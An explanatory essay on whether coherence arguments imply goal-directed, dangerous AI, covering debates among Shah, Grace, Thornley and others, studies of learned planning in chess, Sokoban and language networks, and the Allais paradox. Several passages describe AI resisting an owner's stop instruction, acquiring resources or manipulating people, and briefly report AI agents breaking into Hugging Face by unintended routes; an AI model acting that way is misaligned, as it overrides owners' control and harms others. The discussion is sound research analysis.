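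The function needs a small correction if somebody might switch the robot off. If the robot earns one point for each matching movement, it could score more by breaking its pattern once to protect itself and then collecting points for longer. A commenter suggested awarding no more points after the first deviation, which removes that incentive, and Shah accepted the correction.

Unlike Shah's robot, a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have reason to gather spare parts and prevent anyone from turning it off. Shah's robot may be no more than motors wired to a random number generator. If it breaks down, its function rewarded breaking down at that moment.

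Shah concludes that coherence alone is compatible with any behaviour, including harmless behaviour, so it cannot imply danger. He adds that in a world without chance, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more than transitive preferences, and he finds it hard to believe that anyone could derive a catastrophe from transitivity. He is arguing against the claim that intelligence by itself makes a system goal-directed, and he leaves open whether people are likely to build goal-directed systems anyway. He does expect a system that explicitly represents a utility function and maximizes it to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple, unlike a list of twitches.

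Ronny Fernandez replied that Shah's function is a true but poor description of the robot. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the robot just as well as a much longer program that models the whole world and works out which twitches the function rewards. On Fernandez's view, which resembles Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximizer. Shah agreed that this captures part of what people mean by the term, but he didn't think it could support an argument for AI risk, because many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and they don't need to worry that it will take over the world.

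### The gym bot and the parked cars

Grace (2021) replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argued that coherence may rule out no behaviour but still make some behaviours much more likely than others. She also argued that being able to describe a system as coherent doesn't show that it is coherent, because that depends on the system's actual preferences and beliefs.

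Grace imagines an assistant bot that offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to upgrade to a $7-a-week membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week but gets nothing beyond what the $5 membership included.

An observer could explain all of this by supposing that the bot likes agreeing to things, or prefers talking to the gym's sales bot over ending the conversation. But suppose the bot wants its owner to have money and a gym membership, preferably a better one, and weighs these inconsistently. When it upgraded, it treated the mornings as worth at least $2 a week, and when it took the discount, it treated them as worth at most $1. By its own preferences, it is giving away a dollar a week for nothing, so it has a reason to change even if an observer could excuse its behaviour.

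This reply assumes that preferences can exist inside a system, separately from what it does. Grace defends the assumption by comparing two parked cars. The couple in one car are enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and each blocks the other's plan. Neither car is moving, so their current behavior is the same, but the first couple will probably stay, while the second will probably resolve their argument and drive off. Similarly, a robot that twitches because of conflicting urges might stop if it could notice and resolve the conflict, whereas a robot wired to a random number generator would carry on twitching.

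Grace still has to explain why a system that becomes more coherent should also become more goal-directed, since Shah's twitching robot is perfectly coherent by its own function. She expects a system that becomes more coherent to want much the same things as before, with less conflict among them. For example, an agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure like twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue purchases, or something unrelated to balls. Removing the conflict also reduces waste. Two people who keep taking the wheel from each other to drive to different places will not get as far in any direction as either would alone. AI systems with preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, so they are unlikely to end up caring about a particular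 series of twitches. Grace offers these as plausible hypotheses and supports them only with examples like the balls and the two drivers.

### Three routes from an argument to a change

An argument does not change a machine by being correct. Grace lists three routes by which incoherence could lead to change:

1. The agent has an incentive to reform its own preferences.
2. The processes that produce the agent, such as deliberate design or selection for success, have an incentive to make it more coherent.
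3. Coherent agents have some advantage in competition with incoherent ones.

Grace explains only self-reform in detail. She notes that it requires machinery for noticing incoherence, caring about it and making changes, and that it is unclear whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

Training could produce coherence without any of that machinery. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of coherence arguments, argued in a later reply to Shah that if training grades a system on the outcomes it reaches, strategies that go in circles will score poorly, so the system should not end up favoring circular trades. This is a good reason to expect some coherence, but it relies on a fact about how people train AI systems, and Shah's complaint was that the theorems are not enough without some such fact.

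Owners and designers may also push systems toward something other than coherence. Suppose an owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but her AI system buys her one for $15 on a Tuesday because it always values red balls more on Tuesdays. The system's preferences are consistent, but she still has a reason to change it. AI Impacts notes that it is unclear whether outside parties have any reason to make a system coherent beyond wanting its preferences to match their own.

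Whether competition favours coherent systems depends on what the competitors need to survive. One participant in the debate imagined a class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market. They don't care how much money they finish with and only want the prices to show their favourite numbers, so they leave obvious opportunities for profit everywhere. Another participant replied that the teenagers would soon run out of money and coherent traders would then dominate the market. Both could be right, because the market would remove the teenagers without making any of them more coherent. It would remove them only because a player without money has to stop trading.

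### Health points

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought Grace's reply didn't address the main problem, which is that nobody has explained what it would mean for a real agent to be a coherent utility maximizer. If a system's utility function is whatever fits its behaviour, the twitching robot counts as one. Grace appeals to inner preferences instead, but in a footnote she suggests that part of a system may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes. Ngo thought this defines preferences by behaviour again, so Shah's objection still applies.

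Ngo compared utility to health points in video games. A character dies when its health points reach zero, and somebody could prove theorems about such games, such as that having more health points is always good. Real people also die if they take too much damage, but it doesn't follow that a human body has a number of health points. Ngo thinks utility is likewise easy to reason about in some formal settings, but that nobody yet understands well how it relates to real minds.

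Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that health points could be very useful. He argued that a proof that the best way to decide which patients to treat first involved such a number would be a great advance, even without a precise definition of damage. Ngo agreed that the number might help doctors set priorities, but said that a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells, tissues or metabolic pathways. He thinks people who reason about the design of advanced AI in terms of utility make a similar mistake.

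The example of the parked cars does not fully answer Ngo, because it takes for granted what a preference is. Each partner is a person whose desires we already know how to recognize. With a neural network, somebody would first have to find the parts that correspond to the two partners. But a more modest version of Grace's claim still holds. A system can contain a real conflict, and resolving it can change what the system does, even if nobody can write down the utility function it is supposedly approaching.

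### From weak goals to strong goals

Shah told Grace that she had misunderstood what he was arguing against, which was the idea that a superintelligent system must care about things because it is intelligent. He had no objection to concluding that an agent that cares about fairly simple things should maximize expected utility. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that applies stored specialist knowledge, would not care about anything. He also thought it questionable at best whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about things.

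Grace suggested separating the step from intelligence to weak goals from the step from weak goals to strong ones. Shah agreed that this was basically right. Coherence arguments concern how weak goals become strong. For example, an agent that twitches because of flickering urges toward different outcomes might come to pursue some of those outcomes systematically. But the arguments give no reason to think that an intelligent system will have goals in the first place.

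Neither of them claimed to know how strong the effect is. Grace pictured a force pulling systems up a gradient of goal-directedness. She thought the force was probably absent at the very bottom, but she did not know whether it became substantial just above the bottom or only in a few places near the top. The risk argument depends on the answer, because a force that is strong along the whole gradient would pull even a modestly goal-directed assistant toward maximization. If the force acts only near the top, the assistant would stay more or less as its designers made it.

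### Are there any coherence theorems?

Even an agent that clearly has preferences may have no reason to become a utility maximizer. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" to argue otherwise. These theorems are supposed to show that any agent that cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which are worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked the cited theorems and found that none of them shows this.

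| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Expected utility can represent preferences that satisfy certain axioms | They do not concern dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose beliefs violate the rules of probability can end up accepting bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs but not preferences |
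| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | A policy escapes domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility for a suitable probability distribution | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

That leaves money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley focuses on the pump for Completeness because Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

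An agent that faces two options has to choose something, but it can still violate Completeness, because it can lack a preference in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference either, and may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and an agent with even one violates Completeness.

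This agent could also lose money to a money pump, but its preferences don't force it to. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar. It might trade both for the album, because it doesn't prefer what it has, and then trade the album for the egg alone, because it doesn't prefer the album to that either. It would then be a dollar poorer. It can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it would refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

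Thornley proves that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A in order to choose between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them was not worse than A. The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A and left only C, which was worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would have taken A in the first place.

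An agent that doesn't know what it will be offered might turn something down and then find that every remaining option is worse. Thornley would blame the agent's ignorance, not its preferences, and ignorance can cost a utility maximizer money too. Gustafsson argues that escaping money pumps by being resolute, which means sticking to an earlier plan, has its own problems. Thornley's policy is a mild form of resoluteness, since under the stated conditions it never overrides a preference. An agent that follows it would still fail Tarsney's test for a true maximizer, because its choice between the album and the egg depends on what it turned down earlier.

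Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent puts a price on every switch from one possible world to another. If it would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Otherwise a trader could profit by leading it around the cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, and a utility maximizer has to satisfy stronger conditions. Shah noted that the theorem also assumes Completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch.

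Shah and Thornley agreed about the mathematics in the end. Shah accepted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, although he found the definition odd and thought that informal statements of theorems always leave out some assumptions. He would prefer that researchers either highlight or argue for the assumption that an AI system has goals.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* defended Completeness as reasonable and urged Thornley to describe a realistic case in which a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system has incomplete preferences. Thornley answered that he was working on it. Other researchers later argued that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that fill in the gaps. Thornley replied that they had considered only agents with one short-sighted rule for accepting trades, which do fall for pumps like the one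 with the egg. He added that people could deliberately build agents whose preferences stay incomplete.

An agent with incomplete preferences could still be harmful. Someone who cannot rank the egg against the album still prefers eleven dollars to ten, and an AI system with a few such gaps in its preferences might seek energy as much as any maximizer would. But Thornley's argument weakens the case that every sufficiently advanced system will end up with a single utility function.

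### A repair that leaves the cycle in place

Self-reform can also go wrong when the agent is willing and able to change. Grace illustrates this with her cycle of apples, bananas, oranges and pears. The agent prefers oranges to pears when it compares them directly. But it also prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, and it values bananas and oranges equally, which implies that pears are better than oranges. The agent notices the contradiction and tries to resolve it by valuing oranges and pears equally.

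Before: apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

After: apples > bananas = oranges = pears > apples

The preferences still form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. Suppose again that the agent pays one cent for each improvement and accepts an equally good fruit for free. Before the repair, a trader could take it from an apple to a pear, an orange, a banana and back to an apple for three cents, because only the trade from orange to banana was free. After the repair, the trade from pear to orange is also free, so the circuit costs the agent two cents, and repeating it can still take all the agent's money, though more slowly.

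If the agent had reversed its preference for pears over apples, the cycle would have disappeared, but it happened to revise a different comparison. Grace guesses that failed repairs like this are probably rarer than repairs that help, but she says that she doesn't know and that the example may not be a great model of incoherent systems. Still, the example shows that a system can revise itself to remove a contradiction without getting any closer to having a utility function.

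### Measuring the pressure

Grace points out that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. People still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, a problem about gambles, which suggests that the force toward coherence can be weak. But she adds that well-designed computers have done some things far faster than human evolution did, and that the force depends on how difficult reform is for a particular mind. Evolution may even have favoured some apparent incoherence, for instance if hypocrisy benefits social animals.

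A better estimate would start from the conditions that must hold before an agent changes. AI Impacts lists four rough ones for an agent to reform without outside intervention. The agent has to detect the inconsistency. The realistic chance of loss has to be large enough to make the problem a priority. The possibility of loss has to motivate the agent to become coherent, since it might instead conclude that losing money is good because each exchange along the way was good. Finally, the agent has to be able to change its own preferences.

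An experimenter could test these conditions on an assistant like Grace's gym bot. She could let it handle ordinary purchases for several months, giving it a record of its past decisions and permission to rewrite its own instructions. She would measure how much money it lost through inconsistent choices, how many of those choices it detected, and how often it changed its priorities in response. She would also have to test it on unfamiliar trades, because it might have learned to refuse one kind of bad deal without changing its preferences. Comparing it with assistants that lacked permission to rewrite their instructions would show how much of any improvement came from self-reform.

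There is also no single scale for measuring the improvement. The fruit agent's repair did not reduce the number of cycles, but it cut the money lost on each circuit by a third. An experimenter could count the remaining cycles to test whether systems approach a utility function, or measure the money lost to test whether they have a reason to keep reforming.

Pressure from designers depends more on how much the inconsistency costs than on whether the system detects it. The gym bot wastes $52 a year. If correcting it took $500 of an engineer's time, nobody would bother for a single bot, but a company with 10,000 of them would be losing $520,000 a year. Researchers can look for pressure from training by comparing versions of a system, for instance by checking whether larger language models have more consistent preferences. To detect competitive pressure, they would have to follow a population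 of systems and see whether the more coherent ones gained users or resources, after accounting for differences in capability.

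## A house-tidying machine made of reflex rules: could weak pseudo-agents do the work we want?

Grace describes a machine made of reflex rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". Under another rule, if the machine is standing in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them to its waist. Together the rules act like "a kind of vector field of motions", because in every situation each part of the machine has a direction to move in. Grace expects that someone could build such a machine to tidy a house reliably or run a social media presence.

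Because the machine doesn't search for new routes, it is reliable only in the house it was tuned for. If it has no rule for a locked wardrobe, the coats stay on the floor. It also won't make itself more coherent without a rule that starts the change. Grace allows one exception, a machine whose existing reflexes move its thoughts in ways that lead it to change itself.

Whether weak pseudo-agents like this one could do most of the work people want from AI depends on how wide a range of situations the rules can handle, what buyers will pay for, and what kinds of systems training produces.

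### How many rules a house needs

Suppose a house contains 50 movable objects, and each can lie in any of 20 places. The objects can be arranged in 20^50 ways, or about 10^65. A designer could never write a separate rule for each arrangement, and a machine that read a billion rules a second would need about 10^56 seconds to get through the list, when the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

The rules therefore have to generalize. The easiest way is to treat each object separately, with rules such as "if the red mug is on the sofa, take it to the kitchen shelf". These rules are still plainly reflexes, and 1,000 of them are enough to cover all 10^65 arrangements of 50 objects in 20 places.

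Objects that get in each other's way are harder to handle. Covering every pair of objects in every pair of places takes 1,225 × 400 = 490,000 rules, and covering every group of three takes about 157 million. Long before writing that many, the designer would want a more general rule, such as "if an object blocks the way, move it aside, unless that would block something else". To apply this rule, the machine has to predict the result of a move and compare it with the alternatives.

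So reflex rules can generalize without planning. The rule "if it is clothing, take it to the wardrobe" works on a coat the designer never saw, but the machine is still only reacting to what is in front of it. It begins to plan when it predicts the results of possible actions and compares them. Fixed rules can do this too, since every computer program that searches for plans consists of simple instructions. We therefore learn little from knowing that a machine is made of "if X, then Y" rules unless we also know what the rules compute together.

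### What buyers will pay for

Grace argues that people pay for goal-directedness because it saves them from working out a strategy. A system that is not an agent might do almost all the same thinking, but a person would have to decide what the objective required and ask the system for each piece. A weak pseudo-agent takes over some of this work, though Grace concedes that a utility maximizer would take over more.

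However, the buyer also has to live with the side effects. If a near-maximizer does great damage whenever its goal differs slightly from its owner's, it will probably cause smaller trouble well before that. A tidying machine of this kind might throw out the children's toys, because a house with fewer things in it is easier to keep tidy. Grace concludes that the market will favour a level of agency that gives users much of what they want without side effects bad enough to make it not worthwhile. She adds that this is probably more agency than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people. Some invented figures show how both claims can hold:

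| Machine | Value to buyer | Cost of side effects to buyer | Harm to others | Buyer's net gain | Net gain for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex rules | 100 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Plans within its task | 150 | 20 | 40 | 130 | 90 |
| Near-maximizer | 170 | 60 | 100 | 110 | 10 |

The buyer chooses the machine that plans within its task. Society as a whole would be slightly better off with the reflex machine, but nobody wants the near-maximizer.

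As minor evidence, Grace remarks that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who try to advance the company in unforeseen ways. This is anecdotal, and the preference surely depends on the job. For example, companies pay chief executives far more than clerks, partly in the hope that the executives will devise new strategies.

Two AI researchers, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, replied to Grace in 2022. They agreed that people will mostly avoid building systems they know will turn out badly, but doubted that people will always know. Bad outcomes might build up without anyone noticing, or the methods for keeping systems under control might work up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly, with no chance to try again. In the table, the buyer might estimate the near-maximizer's side effects at 10 when they are really 60, expect a gain of 160, and choose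 it.

Jenner and Treutlein also argued that competition makes objectives harder to achieve. A system that places advertisements very well might be enough to win an election and still be harmless. If the other party buys one too, a harmless system may no longer be enough. This seems right for elections, markets and wars, but tidying a house doesn't get harder when the neighbours buy a better machine.

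### Objectives that nobody can yet achieve

Jenner and Treutlein's main reply does not rely on utility maximization. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, however it works inside. The reflex machine meets this definition, but they would not worry about it, because they think the danger depends on how difficult the objective is. They agree that a system could drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. But if all of humanity cannot currently achieve an objective, such as preventing all diseases, then a system that reliably achieves it must "find new and strange routes", which Grace said a weak pseudo-agent would not do.

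As they say, this is almost true by definition, because a designer cannot write rules for a route that nobody knows. They also claim that most new routes to a difficult objective include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They accept that harmless routes should exist too, but think nobody yet knows how to make a system keep to them when the objective is hard enough. As evidence, they note that training AI systems to achieve objectives routinely has unintended side effects.

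Whether a new route is likely to be harmful depends on what the system can do. A chess program may find a move that no human has considered, but it can still only make chess moves. A program that proposes drug molecules can search parts of chemistry that no chemist has explored, but it can't buy a laboratory or mislead a regulator. Preventing all diseases, however, requires running trials, building factories and persuading governments, and money and influence would often be useful to a single system in charge of all that. The reply is therefore strong against a system that can act in many ways, but much weaker against a tool that can only make one kind of proposal.

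It also matters who finds the route. Jenner and Treutlein's near-definition applies to whatever achieves the objective, which could be several thousand people with a hundred narrow tools. One tool might predict protein shapes and another flag side effects in trial records, while people decide what to do next. Jenner and Treutlein anticipated this, at least for systems that only give advice, and said their argument then applies to the people and the AI together. But the people in that combination can reject a step because it would hurt someone, which the feared system would not do.

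Human strategists with narrow tools could probably do a great deal of the work, but only if they understand the steps of a plan and have time to check them. This arrangement is least stable when people are competing with each other. If a plan has 10,000 steps and a team can check 100 a day, a competitor who skips the checking finishes 100 days earlier.

### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has warned about AI risk since the 2000s, answered Grace's essay more bluntly. He allowed that narrow systems that do not optimize can exist, but said they won't matter. He gave no argument there, but one possible argument is that a million harmless tidying machines offer no protection against one dangerous system. This is a fair point if a single system could overpower everyone else and their machines. Otherwise, the proportion of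 dangerous systems matters a good deal.

In 2023 Soares argued that success at long tasks goes together with wanting things "in the behaviorist sense", which is a reason to think that weak pseudo-agents will also fall short as workers. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever it feels or does not feel. Long projects run into surprises, so a system that finishes them has to keep finding new ways to reach its target.

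Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose each step of a task has a 1 per cent chance of a surprise that no rule covers, and a reflex machine fails at the first such surprise.

| Steps in the task | Chance of meeting no surprise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

A machine that cannot recover will almost never finish the longest task on its own, but it could stop and call its owner. It would call about ten times in a task of 1,000 steps, which many owners would put up with. At 100,000 steps it would call about 1,000 times, and the owner would start to look for a machine that solved more problems by itself. So people can supply the recovery that Soares has in mind, but they must step in more times as the task gets longer.

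Soares and Yudkowsky developed the point in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A chess program that guards its pieces and presses its attacks acts as though it wants to win, and they treat whether it feels anything as a separate question. They argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks will tend to produce such behaviour, because acting as though one wants a result is an effective way to get it. They add that the system may come to want something other than what its trainers intended.

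This is a good argument that useful systems will be persistent, but a weaker one that they will be persistent about everything. A machine may look for another way into a locked wardrobe and still stop when its owner tells it to. It becomes dangerous if it treats the owner's instruction as another obstacle. The definition of wanting doesn't settle whether it will, because "many different obstacles" need not include that one. This is a real possibility, since AI agents took routes that nobody intended when they broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

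### Look-ahead in a chess network

Grace guessed in 2022 that training mostly produces something like the reflex machine, "at least at present". Researchers have since looked for planning inside trained networks, and a chess program was among the first they examined.

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate program for searching through future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network takes in a position and scores the legal moves in a single pass through its 15 layers. From outside it looks like a pure reflex, yet it is rated above 2600 on Lichess.

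The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should contain information about the rook's move before the knight moves.

To check, they made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that affected the strong network's output but hardly affected the weak one's. They then ran the strong network on the original position, but replaced its internal activity at one square in one layer with the activity from the changed position. If the network then gave the right move a lower probability, the original activity at that square had held information the network needed to find the move.

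The network's choice of move depended unusually heavily on its activity at the square where the rook would land two moves later. Substituting that activity in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13. The largest effect among the 61 squares without a special role in the puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to about 37. A simple classifier (a "probe") could also identify the future move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

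Jenner and colleagues chose hard positions and followed only one line of play, so they did not show that the network compares plans. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network considers several lines and handles information up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so varies greatly between positions.

A network can also look ahead and then fail to use the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten", the middle layers had the winning move but the final output was a different one. Filters like those of the earlier study gave them 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones. The look-ahead worked normally in the forgotten puzzles,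 and nearly half of them ended in checkmate.

The later layers seem to favour quiet, safe moves, and 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. The training target was not at fault, because when the researchers ran the search that sets it on these puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the winning move.

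This is a measured case of a system that finds an effective way to reach its goal and doesn't use it. Training on one objective, in a game with perfectly clear rules, produced both a planner and habits that can override it. The habits offer only limited reassurance, because the complete engine, with its search program switched back on, finds the forgotten moves if it has enough time.

### Plans in a box-pushing network

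Being good at recognizing patterns might help a lot in chess, but Sokoban leaves less room for mistakes. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid and cannot pull them back, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. Using probes, they could read from its activity, square by square, where it would later walk and which way it would push each box. The predicted pushes mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, as one would expect if it was using the time to plan.

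To test whether these plans drove the behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added activity that stood for "never" along the short route, and activity that stood for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In the last of the network's three layers, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Patterns from untrained probes succeeded in 27.8 per cent of cases for walking and 4.1 per cent for pushing. The network seemed to extend its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and to drop routes that turned out to be blocked.

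Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design with only 1.29 million parameters. A probe could predict its box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. The network sometimes paced in circles before a push it couldn't undo, although every step reduced its reward, and its plan changed 60 per cent faster while it paced. The researchers could not find any place where it scored alternative plans and picked the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that it improves one plan by rules of thumb instead of searching among several. Such a system would plan without anything that works like a utility function over plans.

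Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that the network stores those plans as activity meaning, in effect, "if a box is here, push it this way". This is the kind of "if X, then Y" rule that Grace imagined, except that the network forms a new set of rules for each puzzle. Fixed connections learned in training extend a path from one square to the next, and obstacles suppress it. Together, these reflexes plan routes for puzzles the network has never seen.

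This weakens the idea that a system made of reflexes cannot find new routes. It doesn't make the network dangerous, because its routes contain only steps up, down, left and right.

### Where researchers found heuristics instead

Other trained networks look much more like a large collection of separate reflexes. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models do arithmetic. To work out 226 − 68, a child follows a procedure that works for any pair of numbers, whereas the models relied on neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raises the likelihood of answers that fit its pattern, and their combined effect makes 158 the most likely answer. The researchers classified 91 per cent of the most important neurons for each operation as rules of thumb like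 these.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that predicted the orbits of planets accurately, even in solar systems that were new to it. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, which anyone who understood Newton's law could work out. Its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the sample of solar systems. The researchers concluded that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics that failed on a new task.

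According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), a well-studied network trained on the board game Othello keeps an internal picture of the board but still relies on various brittle rules of thumb for its predictions.

The difference between these results may come from the tasks. A network can predict a planet's next position from patterns in its recent positions, and it isn't penalized in training for missing the law behind them. In Sokoban, a network that doesn't look ahead pushes boxes into corners and loses reward. If the tasks do explain the difference, training produces planning where the task requires it, and Soares is at least partly right about long tasks. This is only a plausible reading of a handful of studies, because nobody has trained one network on both kinds of task and compared the results.

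### Planned and improvised rhymes

Language models are the hardest case to interpret, because they learn to predict text and planning sometimes helps them do that. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and studied how it reached a second line ending in "rabbit". According to Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), they found activity for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they inserted activity for another word there, the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of 25 poems. They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

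Results for smaller models are mixed. Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, solved the same rhyming task by improvising, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). But *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with one to 32 billion parameters, a range that includes Gemma-2-2B's size. The studies may disagree partly because they use different tests for planning.

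Jacopin tried to reproduce the Claude result on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Inserting a word's activity at the line break made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not change. He then replaced everything the model had computed at the line break with its activity from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

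Jacopin does not consider this a refutation, because his tools were much coarser than Anthropic's and his models were probably hundreds of times smaller. Two of his four models belong to the Qwen3 family. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), whom he cites, found rhyme planning in that family and argue that it emerges as models grow. If they are right, Grace's guess about reflexes fits small language models better than large ones, and she had already granted that the systems of her day were not the ones to worry about.

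## A human being: goals without one utility function

Grace calls humans pseudo-agents "at best", but she also finds them close enough to utility maximizers to be alarming. Both claims can be true, because people can be effective without being consistent. A woman who can't decide what her free time is worth may still build a business and buy out her rivals. Researchers have been measuring human inconsistency since the 1950s, so there is far more evidence about it than about inconsistency in most AI systems.

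### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case in 1953. It consists of two separate choices between gambles, which textbooks now usually give in dollars:

| Gamble | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. The same people often choose D over C, because a 10 per cent chance is hardly less than an 11 per cent chance and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million. Each choice seems sensible by itself, but no expected-utility function fits both.

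Let U5, U1 and U0 be the utilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing. Someone who prefers A to B must have

U1 > 0.10 × U5 + 0.89 × U1 + 0.01 × U0

Subtracting 0.89 × U1 from both sides leaves

0.11 × U1 > 0.10 × U5 + 0.01 × U0

Someone who prefers D to C must have

0.10 × U5 + 0.90 × U0 > 0.11 × U1 + 0.89 × U0

Subtracting 0.89 × U0 from both sides leaves

0.10 × U5 + 0.01 × U0 > 0.11 × U1

These results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, so even great caution can't explain the person's choices. The choices violate the Independence axiom. A and B share an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, C and D share an 89 per cent chance of nothing, and the two pairs are otherwise identical.

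The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a version with smaller sums in 1979. Of 72 people, 82 per cent took the certain prize in one choice and 83 per cent took the riskier gamble in the other, so most of them must have chosen inconsistently. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found modern decision theory, made the same choices when he first saw the problem, then changed his mind. Most people seem less willing to change their minds. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky had people read arguments for and against the axiom, and most of those who had violated it stood by their choices.

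A defender of expected utility can say that getting nothing is worse after turning down a certain million, because it brings regret. If people feel this regret, the bad outcomes of B and D differ, and the contradiction disappears. But an observer who can add such details freely can make any behaviour consistent with maximising expected utility, as Shah did for his twitching robot.

The Allais pattern gives little reason to think that an agent won't seek power. People who choose A and D still want more money and will take risks to get it, though no single utility function captures how they weigh those risks.

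### Twenty-five budget lines

A pair of gambles can show that someone breaks a rule, but not how badly. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) measured how inconsistent people's choices were, using 1,182 adults from a panel that represents Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red one by choosing a position on a line on a graph. The slope of the line set how many blue points she gave up for each extra red point. The computer then picked one account at random, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it paid her for one randomly chosen round, at one euro for every four points.

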